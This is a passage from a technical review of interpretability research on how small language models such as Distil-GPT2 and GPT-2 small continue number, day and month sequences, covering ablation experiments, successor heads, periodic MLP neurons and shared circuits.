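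The first MLP layer probably does part of the counting instead. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for small sets of weights that can predict the next token from the current token alone. About 10 million weights were enough in models of every size, and the largest share of them was in the first MLP layer. In the full models, the first layer also turns the vectors sharply away from the current token and towards the next one. Chang and Bergen did not test Distil-GPT2, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that its early representations are almost identical to those of GPT-2 small, so the result probably applies to it too. Teplica's ablations left every MLP layer in place, so the first one may have affected the results.

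### Six heads out of 72

The circuit search used resample ablation on attention heads. For example, Teplica could run the model on " 147 148 149 150", store the heads' outputs, and then substitute some of them while running the model on " 325 326 327 328". The substituted outputs come from a prompt whose numbers are different (here 178 lower at every position) but also count upwards. In one random pair of prompts in ten, the first numbers share a last digit, so the last digits match at every position.

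Teplica found by trial and error that six heads (2.6, 2.7, 2.11, 3.10, 4.1 and 4.9) gave an accuracy of 0.86 with all the MLP layers intact and the other 66 heads ablated. None of the six is in layers 0, 1 or 5. By layer 2, the early MLP layers have already processed each number at its own position, so the heads may be moving a processed version of the number rather than its raw embedding. Teplica does not describe what each head attends to.

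Teplica did not prune the MLP layers, so this result does not mean that 8% of the heads do 86% of the counting. The MLP layers contain two thirds of the weights in the model's layers, so Teplica kept about 69% of those weights, including the six heads. The MLP layers also receive the latest number without attention, because " 328" is already the token at the last position. They could in principle compute much of " 329" from that alone.

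The missing figure is the accuracy with all 72 heads ablated and only the MLP layers intact. Call it $m$. The share of the attention heads' contribution that the six heads recover is then

$$\frac{0.86 - m}{0.998 - m}$$

The six heads would recover about 85% of what attention contributes if $m$ were 0.1, but only 54% if it were 0.7. Teplica does not report $m$, so the score of 0.86 shows that the set does the task fairly well, but not how much of that performance comes from the heads. Since the search was by trial and error, another set of six might do as well or better.

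Head 4.1's likely counterpart in GPT-2 small is head 9.1, which *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small* connects with incrementing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the two heads' attention patterns on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1503 to the year 15", where the model should produce a later year, and found a mean correlation of 0.945. They describe this as the smaller model remapping the larger one's head into a shallower layer. A simpler explanation may be initialization. Distil-GPT2 was initialized with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 small, so if its layer 4 started as a copy of layer 9, the two heads began with identical weights. In either case, the correlation only shows that the heads attend to similar positions. Whether 4.1 also writes the successor, as a successor head would, depends on its OV map, which neither study tested.

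### Do the heads back each other up?

Developers often train language models with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so rewards redundancy. Teplica expected to find redundancy among the six heads and looked for it by ablating them in pairs. The test compares the accuracy lost when both heads are missing with the sum of the losses when each is missing alone. In this invented example, accuracy starts at 0.86:

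| How heads A and B work | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: B needs A's output | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Separate: each handles different prompts | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Backup: either can do the whole job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Removing both heads leaves an accuracy of 0.56 in every row. Adding the losses from removing each head alone gives the right prediction for the separate heads, but predicts 0.26 for the relay, which is too low, and 0.86 for the backup pair, which is too high. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later formalised much the same distinction in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, using the names AND gate (relay), ADDER gate (contributions that add up) and OR gate (backup).

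For most of the 15 pairs among the six heads, Teplica found that accuracy with both heads removed was close to the prediction from removing each one alone. The pairs that include head 4.1 were the exception, and they form a separate branch in the plot of predicted against observed accuracy. Teplica does not say in the text whether removing these pairs reduced accuracy more or less than predicted, so 4.1 could be partly redundant or could depend on the others. Four of the other five heads are in earlier layers, which would fit a chain of heads passing information forward to 4.1.

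Teplica concluded that there was little redundancy within the set. The model as a whole may have more, because a search for a small set tends to leave out backups, and testing pairs within the set can't find them. Chen and colleagues make the same point about circuit searches in general, arguing that ablation-based searches can find all of an AND or ADDER gate, but at best part of an OR gate.

The effect can be large, as the backup heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small show. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing those three together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A researcher could look for a similar effect in Distil-GPT2 by pairing each of the six counting heads with each of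 the 66 other heads in the intact model. That makes 396 pairs, a small job for a model of this size.

Additive losses are also weaker evidence of independence than they look. Teplica notes that a pair may work differently on different prompts. For example, if the same two heads behaved like the invented relay pair above on half the prompts and like the backup pair on the other half, each single ablation would cause an average loss of 0.15 and the double ablation an average loss of 0.30. The losses would add exactly, even though the heads were never independent.

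The replacement data may have helped make the losses look additive. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on how strongly a component's effect can depend on the rest of the model. This limit shrinks as the replacement input's activations get closer to the original ones. Two counting runs have a lot in common, so a less similar replacement might have revealed stronger interactions among the same six heads.

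### The MLP neurons

Teplica also ablated MLP neurons one at a time and examined how the most important 0.5% (about 92, if the percentage refers to the whole model) respond to different numbers. The last digit explains most of the behaviour of about a third of these neurons. For example, neuron 413 in layer 1 activates much more strongly on numbers ending in 1 than on others.

Another third vary slowly as the numbers increase, often without any obvious regularity. One such neuron is active mostly for numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140. These neurons could help the model track a number's approximate size, which can't be determined from the last digit, but that is a guess.

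Some neurons mix the two patterns. Teplica separated them with a Fourier transform, which breaks a curve into waves and measures the strength of each. Neuron 413's spectrum has a strong peak at a frequency of 36, meaning 36 waves across the roughly 360 single-token numbers, or one every ten numbers. A neuron whose activations look messy combines a wave of period 10 with one of about 26. Several neurons have periods of 2, 2.5 or 5, and several others have periods of about 26, 60 or 100. The short periods fit the base-10 pattern, because waves of period 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2 are enough to build any response that depends only on the last digit.

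The most important neuron is in layer 4 and has period 5. Ablating it lowers the probability of the correct token by several percentage points. It and a couple of other neurons in layer 4 matter several times more than any neuron in another layer. A neuron with an exact period of 5 responds identically to " 144" and " 149", so it could promote both " 145" and " 150" but couldn't distinguish between them. The model would need other information to do that, such as whether the number is odd or even, and Teplica found an important neuron of period 2 in layer 2.

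Layer 4 also stands out on the greater-than prompts, where Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the layer-4 MLP, head 4.1 and the layer-5 MLP made the largest direct contributions to the prediction. This overlap with the counting results may mean that the two tasks share some computation, although choosing a later year is not the same as choosing the next number.

The embeddings already contain the last digit of each number, so the neurons don't have to compute it. Teplica ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the embeddings of the single-token numbers. The first ten directions all had patterns of period 10 on top of slower variation, often as spikes at multiples of ten. One of them mostly separated even numbers from odd ones. A neuron in an early layer could respond to numbers ending in 1 by using this information.

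If the embeddings have period-10 structure, many neurons that play no part in counting may also respond to the last digit, which is a reason for caution about the proportions. The figure of a third of the important neurons is striking only if the share is lower among the other neurons, and Teplica does not report that share. The activation plots also show what a neuron responds to but not what it writes. The ablations provide some evidence of what the neurons write, most convincingly for the period-5 neuron. Teplica calls the overall evidence for periodic representations "moderate", which seems about right.

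Single neurons may not be the natural unit of analysis. Neurons 1003 and 2599 in layer 5 both have a period of roughly 10 with peaks at last digits 3 and 4, so they seem to share a function. Ablating only one of them could then understate the importance of what they compute together.

### Head 2.4 and recognising a sequence

Teplica found the evidence on sequence detection by accident. The first version of the head experiment took its replacement outputs from random sequences of numbers instead of consecutive ones, which gave substantially different results. Head 2.4 appeared very important in that version but had almost no effect with consecutive replacements, and it is not one of the six heads in the set.

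The difference between the two experiments lies in what the replacement output can still convey:

| Information about the prompt | Replacement from consecutive numbers | Replacement from random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| It consists of numbers | kept | kept |
| The numbers rise by one | kept | lost |
| Which number came last | lost | lost |

Head 2.4 matters only in the experiment with random replacements, which suggests that it helps to detect sequences. If it conveyed the latest number, it would matter in both experiments.

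Its attention pattern also supports this. From any number, the head attends most strongly to the number 1 below it, and somewhat less strongly to the numbers 11 below, 21 below and so on. For example, from " 149" it attends to " 148", then to " 138" and " 128". Teplica found similarly strong peaks when the numbers were in random order and when other text separated them. The head therefore finds these numbers mainly by their content rather than by looking a fixed number of tokens back.

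To see which earlier components produce this pattern, Teplica measured how much more attention the head pays to the 11th token back than to its two neighbours. With $A_{i,j}$ for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, this is

$$A_{i,\,i-11} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{i,\,i-10} + A_{i,\,i-12}\right)$$

In a run of consecutive numbers, the 11th token back is 11 less than the current number. This is a better target than the previous token, because a head could attend to the previous token by position alone. Teplica then ablated the attention heads in layers 0 and 1 and individual neurons in those layers' MLPs. The neurons that mattered for this measure responded to numbers much as the counting neurons did, so the last-digit code appears to support both the attention pattern and the prediction.

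Head 2.4 may have contributed to the six-head result even though it was one of the 66 ablated heads. Its replacement output came from another counting run and would still have signalled a sequence, so the six heads and the MLP layers reach 0.86 in a model that still receives this signal. They might do much worse with random replacements, but Teplica gives no accuracy for that case.

The name "sequence detector" may still overstate what head 2.4 does. The head finds a number's predecessor anywhere earlier in the text, so in the shuffled list " 148 147 149" it would still attend from " 149" to " 148". Finding the exact predecessor is good evidence of counting because it is seldom there by chance. Among 29 random numbers from the single-token range, about three will have the right last digit, but the exact predecessor will be there only about 8% of the time. The model would have to get the order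 of the numbers from something else, perhaps position information in the head's output.

Another, less interesting explanation for the ablation result is that random replacements simply disrupt the model. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Teplica cites for the method, recommends resampling because the substituted output keeps the usual properties of a component's output and loses only its connection to the particular input. This assumes that the replacement comes from the same kind of data as the original. Random lists differ from counting runs, so head 2.4 may respond to them with an output that later layers never receive while the model is counting. The drop in performance might only show that those layers handle such output badly.

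The main problem with this explanation is that the damage was so selective. Teplica names one head that became very important with random replacements, and that head looks for predecessors. General disruption doesn't explain why it would be that head in particular.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes a similar effect in GPT-2 small, in heads whose role researchers understand better. On indirect object identification prompts, four induction heads help detect that a name occurs twice. If the replacement prompts only swap the two names, one name still occurs twice, and none of the four heads ranks among the 26 most important. If the replacements contain three unrelated names, no name repeats, and one of the four heads ranks second.

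A milder form of the objection is harder to dismiss. On a random list, head 2.4 may actively signal that the numbers are not in sequence, which could make the model do worse than if the head had contributed nothing. A researcher could test this by running the model on a shuffled list, replacing only head 2.4's output with its output from a counting run, and checking whether the successor of the last number becomes more likely. Teplica did not try this, and the study gives no figures for the size of the head's effect in either experiment.

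## Successor heads in GPT-2 small and larger models

Researchers know much more about head 9.1 in GPT-2 small than about head 4.1, its likely counterpart in Distil-GPT2, because they directly tested what head 9.1 writes. They first noticed head 9.1 while studying a task that involves no sequence.

### Predicting the next day

In a 2023 study of GPT-2 small, Gould and colleagues used seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each day of the week. The model answers all seven correctly. The researchers first ablated each of the 144 heads individually. Under mean ablation, losing head 10.3 hurt performance the most. Under zero ablation, heads 0.8 and 11.0 looked just as important, perhaps because later layers rely on their average output.

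They then read each head's output with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector and treats the result as a prediction. Head 10.3, whose removal hurts performance most, mainly copies the current day, which is a wrong answer. On six of the seven prompts its top prediction was the current day, and it gave that day an average probability of 0.59.

A plausible reason is that promoting the current day may help to displace words like " tomorrow", which are no use as answers. After layers 8 and 9, " tomorrow" is the model's top prediction on all but one prompt, but by the end of layer 10 it no longer is.

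Head 9.1 supplies the right day, and it is the only head that ranks the correct day above the other six on every prompt. But its top predictions also include irrelevant words and days without the leading space, so the model needs other components as well to produce the right answer.

From the last position, head 9.1 puts on average only 0.21 of its attention on the day and most of the rest on the token that marks the start of the text. *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small* tests what controls this by adding a scaled copy of the output layer's vector for " tomorrow" to the residual stream at the end of layer 8, just before head 9.1 reads it.

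| Multiple of the " tomorrow" vector added | Head 9.1's attention to the day |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.15 |
| 0 (unchanged) | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.75 |

Subtracting the vector also made the correct answer less likely. The negative rows are better evidence than the positive ones, because they show that the head works less well when the model's own " tomorrow" signal gets weaker. Adding five times a vector could have side effects that never occur in normal use. A control with another word, such as " yesterday", would show whether the head responds to the idea of a next day or to time words in general.

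Forcing all of head 9.1's attention onto the day made the model's answers better than normal. Gould and colleagues therefore suggest that the head's usual attention to the start token could be a mistake. It could also be a useful default, because a head that increments whatever it attends to would hurt predictions on most text. Attending to the start token may prevent this until a token like " tomorrow" makes incrementing useful.

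### A model of two heads and two MLPs

The researchers next built a much smaller model from parts of GPT-2 small. The day's embedding passes through MLP 0 and goes straight to heads 9.1 and 10.3, with both heads' attention fixed on the day. The output layer receives only the sum of the two heads' outputs, with nothing carried over from earlier layers. This model answered five of the seven prompts correctly. For Monday it predicted "Tuesday" without the space, and for Sunday it scored Sunday itself too high. Adding MLP 9 corrected both errors. Gould and colleagues think MLP 9 lowers the score of the copied day, although later work disputes that role.

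This reduced model shows what the four components can compute when a researcher sets them up well, but it is weaker evidence of how the full model gets its answer. Because the researcher fixes the attention by hand, the model doesn't have to find the day itself. Removing the earlier layers' contributions to the output also removes the words that compete with the two heads' predictions.

The components generalise to months, which the researchers had not used when choosing them. The same setup solved the equivalent task for 11 of the 12 months, failing only on July, where it predicted " Aug" instead of " August".

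On prompts that contained a single number, the full model did badly at predicting the next number, even for numbers up to 10, and did worse for larger ones. An even simpler setup, with head 9.1's attention fixed on the number, gave the right successor for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100. The model contains a component that can increment these numbers but doesn't use it on this task.

### Scoring a head from its weights

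With its attention fixed on one token, head 9.1 just applies its OV map, which a researcher can test on any token without writing a prompt. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, turned this into a test for every head in a model. For a token $t$, written as a vector with a single 1 at the token's index, they compute

$$s(t) = W_U \, W_O W_V \, \text{MLP}_0(W_E \, t)$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding table, $\text{MLP}_0$ the first MLP layer, $W_O W_V$ the head's OV map and $W_U$ the output layer. They call this chain of maps the effective OV circuit. The result $s(t)$ has one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores show what the head would promote if it attended only to $t$.

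A successor head is an attention head with a successor score above one half. The score is the share of tokens from numbers, days, months, letters and other ordered sequences for which the head favors the next item. To test the head on " Monday", the token's embedding is passed through the first MLP layer and then the head's OV map, which produces the vector that the head would add to the residual stream. The output layer turns this vector into scores for the vocabulary. The head passes if, for example, " Tuesday" gets 7, " Wednesday" 3, " Monday" −2 and no other day more than 2 (these numbers are invented). It would pass even if " the" scored 12, because the successor has to beat only other ordered items.

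The formula includes an MLP, which might do the incrementing instead of the head. This is plausible because Chang and Bergen found that the first MLP layer accounts for much of a model's ability to predict a next token from the current one. Gould and colleagues checked by applying the output layer directly to the first MLP's output, without the head, and this scored under 1%. The MLP may still put the number into a form that makes incrementing easy, but its output does not contain the successor in a form that the output layer can decode.

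Researchers have found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, replicated the finding at Anthropic in an 18-layer model. Their best head succeeded on about 80% of ordered tokens and the next best on about 60%.

The number of successor heads counted in a model depends heavily on the criterion, and a looser one gives a much higher count. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for heads that implement any of 20 relations between tokens, including the relation from a year to the following year. They counted a head if the following year was among its ten highest-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the pairs. GPT-2 XL has 47 such heads out of 1,200, and Pythia-12B has 22. One Pythia-12B head puts the following year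 in its top ten for every pair. Elhelo and Geva have no count for Llama 3.1 because its tokenizer leaves too few years as single tokens.

The head that acts as the main successor head can also change during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Successor heads appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. But in Pythia-160M, the main successor head, 5.9, lost the behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it up. The model's performance on prompts that ask for a later year, a task these heads support, did not fall, so the function seems to be more stable than the head that performs it.

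### Position and type

A single matrix that turns " Monday" into " Tuesday" and " 7" into " 8" could in principle store each pair separately. Gould and colleagues found something more economical. After the first MLP layer, the vector for an ordered token is roughly a sum of two parts, one for its position in the sequence and one for the type of sequence:

$$v(\text{May}) \approx p_5 + q_{\text{month}} \qquad v(\text{fifth}) \approx p_5 + q_{\text{ordinal}}$$

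A successor head then needs only one operation for all of these sequences. It changes $p_5$ to $p_6$ and leaves the type unchanged, which produces " June" or " sixth".

If this split is right, combining the position part of " fifth" with the type part of a month should give a vector that the head treats as " May". Gould and colleagues tested this by fitting linear maps to extract the two parts and recombining parts from different tokens. On cases they had held out from the fitting, the head turned the combined vector into the right successor 90% of the time.

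They also tried Roman numerals, which the fitting had not included, and the head produced the right successor only 12.5% of the time. Reading the combined vector back as the token it should represent, without having the head increment it, worked better. So the low figure may mean that the split does not extend to new sequences, or only that the head is bad at incrementing Roman numerals however they are represented. Ameisen and Batson found a pattern across heads in their model in which each Roman numeral suppresses all Roman numerals. A head with a lot of that pattern would fail the test even if the split were perfect.

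Ameisen and Batson's other results fit the split well. When their best head received "1", it promoted "2" most, but "two", "second" and "February" also scored highly. The head was better at getting the position right than the type. They also ran an independent component analysis, which looks for a few separate patterns that add up to the behaviour of all the heads. One pattern increments items but only partly preserves which sequence they came from. A few others promote a type of item largely regardless of its position.

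### Last digits and a bias upwards

Gould and colleagues analyzed the position part with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes each vector using a small number of directions, or features. They found features for position modulo 10, which for numbers is the last digit. The feature for 5 is active on " 5", " 15" and " 25", and also on " fifth" and " May". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, identified the position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 test tokens. Some individual neurons in the first MLP layer follow the same pattern. This agrees with Teplica's finding that many important neurons in Distil-GPT2 respond to the last digit. Later work describes such codes more exactly as sums of waves.

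A feature can be easy to detect without having any effect on the head, so Gould and colleagues edited the vectors. To turn " 25" into something like " 22", for example, they subtracted the feature for 5, added the feature for 2, and passed the result to the successor head. If the head uses these features, it should promote " 23" instead of " 26". For the numbers from 20 to 29, the edit gave the expected successor in 89% of cases. For months it worked in 53%, and for days and letters it failed.

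The drop for months is not surprising, because position modulo 10 can't distinguish January from November or February from December. People at least number the months when they write dates, but they rarely number the days of the week or the letters of the alphabet. The features may be part of how the model represents numbers, reused for a few other sequences that are linked to numbers in text.

Even for plain numbers, the last digit is not enough to determine the successor. A head that used only the final digit of " 25" would promote " 6", " 16", " 26" and " 36" equally. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads also favour items after the current one over items before it, and that the modulo-10 features do not capture this preference. Ameisen and Batson saw the same bias in their model, where the best head nearly always suppressed earlier items from the same list. For " 25", this bias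 would rule out " 6" and " 16". Something else must still favour " 26" over " 36", most likely a rough representation of the number's size.

The bias would also explain some of the failed edits. Changing the features of " September" to those of " February" is meant to make the head predict " March", but a head that still registers September as the starting point will suppress every earlier month. Sequences that wrap around should cause similar trouble, because Monday follows Sunday but comes first in the usual order. In the next-day study, Sunday was the prompt on which the two-head model copied the current day too strongly, though Gould and colleagues attributed this to head 10.3.

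### What successor heads do on ordinary text

All of the tests so far use tokens that the researchers chose because they have a natural order. Gould and colleagues also ran Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text and examined the predictions for which its successor head mattered most.

| What the text called for | Share of these cases |
|---|---|
| The next item in an order | 43.4% |
| An acronym | 23.8% |
| A larger number | 18.9% |
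| Everything else | 13.9% |

Succession is the largest group but not a majority. The cases that call for a larger number fit the head's upward bias, since a range such as "1850 to" needs a later year but not necessarily the next one. The head also helps to predict acronyms, such as the letters that follow "World Health Organization (", which is harder to connect to incrementing.

Attention heads often have more than one role. Elhelo and Geva sorted their 20 relations into four broad categories and found that 38% of the heads they could classify in GPT-2 XL covered more than one category. The share was 11% in Llama-3.1-70B, so larger models may have the capacity for more specialised heads. The name "successor head" therefore describes only one of the head's functions, and ablating the head can damage abilities other than counting.

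The percentages in the table measure what share of the cases where the head matters involve succession. They don't measure how often the model needs the head to continue a sequence, so the table could look the same even if the model handled most sequences by other means.

An appendix to *Successor Heads* tests this on numbered lists. In all 64 prompts, the successor head had a larger effect on the prediction than any other attention head. The result covers only one type of prompt, and it doesn't show that the model needs this head to continue a list.

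Elhelo and Geva come closer to showing necessity, but they remove more heads. In Pythia-12B, they zeroed the outputs of the heads with the highest next-year scores at the last position, removing up to 150 heads. Accuracy on prompts that ask for the following year fell from 0.92 to 0.00, compared with 0.87 after removing the same number of random heads. Removing the next-year heads lowered accuracy on other relations only from 0.83 to 0.79. The model clearly depends on something in that set, but the set may be so large that the result is little evidence about any one head.

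### What the score leaves out

The successor score assumes that the head attends fully to the latest item. In real text, the OV map doesn't determine where the head attends. Elhelo and Geva, whose method also leaves out attention, measured how much this matters by correlating each head's next-year score, computed from its weights, with what the head promoted in actual prompts. In Pythia-12B, the correlation was 0.90 when they forced each head to attend only to the year and 0.78 when they let it attend normally.

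Ameisen and Batson also note that a head with a high score could contribute nothing to counting, because its output might be too small to change the prediction or later layers might use it for something else. To check, they ran their model on full sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and ablated each head in turn. The three heads with the highest scores ranked first, third and fifth by how much damage ablating them did, so in this model the weights were a good guide to which heads mattered.

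The heads that ranked second and fourth both had low successor scores, and they sit in layers 3 and 5, well below the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. Ameisen and Batson suggest that these earlier heads may influence where the successor heads attend, or may work through later MLP layers. In either case, they would be necessary for continuing the sequence even though they would not increment anything themselves.

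Some component has to signal when to increment, because an incrementing head that attends to " 149" promotes " 150" whether or not the number belongs to a sequence. In the next-day task, the signal from " tomorrow" raises head 9.1's attention to the day. A run of numbers contains no such word. In Distil-GPT2, head 2.4 may supply the signal instead, but Teplica did not test whether head 2.4's output reaches head 4.1.

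Choosing heads by where they attend is also unreliable. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads that attend to the latest item, without checking what they write, and found that removing them had very different effects in three models of about a billion parameters each. To continue a sequence, a head must attend to the latest item and have a suitable OV map, but the successor score measures only the OV map.

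## Numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B

Head 9.1 can increment an item, but other components have to direct it to the right one. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) searched for those components in GPT-2 small, then looked for similar ones in Llama-2-7B. They compared how the models continue numerals ("1 2 3"), number words ("one two three") and months to find out whether a model uses the same components for all three.

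### The prompts and the replacement data

The paper grew out of a short hackathon project. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had published a list of open problems, including how models continue sequences that are common in ordinary language. In *One is 1*, L, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this problem and found by activation patching that head 9.1 mattered most in GPT-2 small for numerals, number words, months and days of the week. They pointed out a flaw in their own ablations. To test numerals up to 10, they used runs of numerals from 11 to 20 as replacement data, but these runs also go up by one and so preserve the sequence signal.

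Lan and colleagues avoided this by replacing each item with a random one of the same type, so that "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4", and by making sure the last two items were never consecutive. They then replaced each ablated component's output with its average over these prompts. This removes information about both the order of the items and which one came last, so a drop in performance doesn't show which of the two a head was carrying. Similar random replacements also made head 2.4 look important in Distil-GPT2.

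Each prompt has four short sentences such as "Anne born in 2.", with a different name each time and a number that goes up by one, followed by an unfinished fifth sentence that the model must complete with the next number. Values run only from 1 to 12, to match the months. Each task has 1,536 prompts, but they contain only eight different runs, from 1–4 to 8–11, and otherwise differ only in their names, objects and verbs. The researchers kept only templates on which the model gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one. The results therefore describe how GPT-2 small continues short sequences that are already easy for it.

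Every prompt ends with the token " in", whereas Teplica's bare runs ended with a number, so the latest number can only affect the prediction if at least one head carries it to the last position. The extra words also make it possible to tell what kind of token a head attends to, which is impossible in a bare run because every token is a number.

### Pruning in sweeps

The search is a form of greedy pruning that starts with all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Performance is the logit difference between the next item and the latest one. Write $C$ for the components still in the circuit, $c$ for the candidate, and $\Delta$ for the average logit difference when everything outside a set is ablated. The candidate stays in the circuit if

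$$\frac{\Delta(C \setminus \{c\})}{\Delta(\text{full model})} < 0.8$$

A backward sweep goes from the last layer to the first and tries removing each layer's MLP before its heads. A forward sweep then goes from the first layer to the last and tries removing the heads before the MLP. The sweeps alternate until one discards nothing. Path patching with the same threshold then prunes the connections between the remaining components.

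The three circuits retain 81.0%, 81.1% and 80.3% of the full model's performance, as a result of the threshold. The numerals circuit has 14 heads, the number-word circuit 19 and the months circuit 13. Eight heads belong to all three, and all but one of the numerals heads are also in the number-word circuit. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits with similar scores for the same task, so they focus on the few heads that appear in most of them.

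Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, reran the numerals search with the same data and also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. This lowered the logit difference from 6.12 to −0.28, so the model needs at least part of the circuit. But the circuit includes MLP 0, which GPT-2 small probably needs for most kinds of text. Ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up would have shown how much of the drop is specific to counting.

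### The proposed steps

Lan and colleagues propose that head 1.5 links each item to earlier items of the same type, for example one numeral to another. Head 4.4 does much the same, but only when the items are in order. Head 7.11 passes this information to the last position. Head 9.1, the successor head, attends from there to the latest item, and MLP 9 finishes changing it to the next one. Using path patching, they found connections from 1.5 and 4.4 to 7.11, and from 4.4 and 7.11 to 9.1, which supports this order.

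Heads 1.5 and 4.4 behave differently on a prompt that mixes months in order with numerals in random order. In head 1.5, months attend to months and numerals attend to numerals. In head 4.4, months still attend to months, but the numerals don't attend to each other. They do when both sequences are in order, so the difference isn't due to a general weakness on numerals. This is the most direct sign among the GPT-2 small results that a component responds to order as well as type.

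Head 4.4 may still do something simpler than detect order. It may just attend from each number to its predecessor, as head 2.4 does in Distil-GPT2, and in a random list the predecessor is often missing or comes later in the text. Haskins and Adams independently match head 4.4 with head 2.4. A list such as "5 9 6" would help distinguish the two accounts. If 4.4 attends from " 6" to " 5" across the " 9", it is attending to predecessors. The published attention maps are averages over many prompts, which could hide such links.

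Haskins and Adams also match 7.11 with Distil-GPT2's head 3.11, and 9.1 with its head 4.1. The second number is the same in every pair, as expected if the smaller model's layers began as copies of layers 4, 7 and 9. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart for head 1.5 and suggest that the smaller model lost it because it wasn't crucial. Another possible reason is that layer 1 wasn't copied.

Head 3.11 is not among the six heads that Teplica found sufficient for counting, yet ablating it on these prompts reduced Distil-GPT2's logit difference by 73%. This is probably because only these prompts require a head to move the latest number.

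The evidence on the roles of heads 1.5 and 7.11 is more mixed. Head 1.5 doesn't link names to names, so it isn't a general detector of similar words. But Haskins and Adams saw it link repeats of " in", and their linear probes suggest that it mainly encodes the previous numeral. That would make its role closer to that of head 4.4 than the proposed steps imply.

At the last position, head 7.11 attends more to recent items than to early ones, which fits the idea that it moves them there. At other positions it mostly attends to the previous token. L and colleagues also saw it attend from the last position to earlier tokens on a prompt that just repeats "A is A", so it may move many kinds of information. Head 7.11 isn't the only component that moves items to the last position. When Haskins and Adams trained probes to read the whole list of numerals from that position, accuracy rose from 8% in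 layer 5 to 41% in layer 6 and 70% in layer 7, so more than half of the gain came a layer before head 7.11.

### What each head contributes

Lan and colleagues removed the main heads one at a time, first from the pruned circuits and then from the intact model. Each cell shows the two resulting drops in performance, in that order.

| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
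| 0.1 | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
| 1.5 | 28% / 14% | 19% / 38% | not in circuit / 13% |
| 4.4 | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| 7.11 | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| 9.1 | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |

Head 0.1 has the largest average loss in the circuits but no clear connection with sequences. Earlier work on indirect object identification found that the head responds to repeated tokens, and these prompts repeat "born in" or a similar phrase in every sentence. Lan and colleagues conclude that the head probably responds to that repetition.

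For numerals, head 9.1 matters much less in the full model than in the circuit. Without 9.1, its best-known successor head, the full model keeps 91% of its logit difference on short runs of numerals. The obvious explanation is that pruning discarded backups that can normally do the head's job. Lan and colleagues also raise the possibility that 9.1 is itself a backup and becomes important only after other components are removed.

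With number words, removing any of the five heads instead does more damage to the full model than to the circuit, although the difference for 9.1 is tiny. Lost backups can't explain this. Some of the discarded heads may push the model towards a wrong answer, and a head like 4.4 may normally suppress them, but nobody has tested that.

### One circuit or three?

If the three tasks use the same components, a circuit found with one task should work on the others. Lan and colleagues tested this by keeping each circuit in turn, ablating everything else, and running all three tasks. They included the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) for comparison.

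| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.0% | 48.4% | 113.5% |
| Number words | 87.4% | 81.1% | 103.6% |
| Months | 43.7% | 32.4% | 80.3% |
| IOI | −6.7% | −15.8% | −9.2% |

The numerals circuit does better on months than the full model, presumably because some of the ablated heads normally make the right month less likely. It also does better than the months circuit, but this comparison is misleading because the search for the months circuit kept discarding useful components until the score was just above 80%. An earlier version of the paper, *Discovering and Interpreting Shared Components for Sequence Continuation Tasks* (Lan and Barez, 2023), explains that the method is meant to find minimal circuits, not the best-performing ones.

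The circuits also transfer unevenly between tasks. The months circuit recovers less than half of the performance on numerals, and only the number-words circuit does well on number words. So the table supports a common core with additions for each task better than a single counting circuit. Months may need fewer components because the next item is more predictable. In real text, a list of months nearly always continues in order, while "1 2 3 4" is sometimes followed by an unrelated number.

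The negative scores in the last row mean that the model ranks the latest item above the next one. The IOI circuit keeps all 12 MLPs and 26 heads and still fails, so general-purpose machinery is a poor explanation for the other rows. But the comparison isn't neutral, because the circuit's main heads copy a name from earlier in the text, and this metric penalises copying the latest item. Random sets with the same number of heads would be a fairer control.

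Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that studies of shared circuits, including this one, don't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. They tested six other tasks on five newer models, with circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4 for another. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs.

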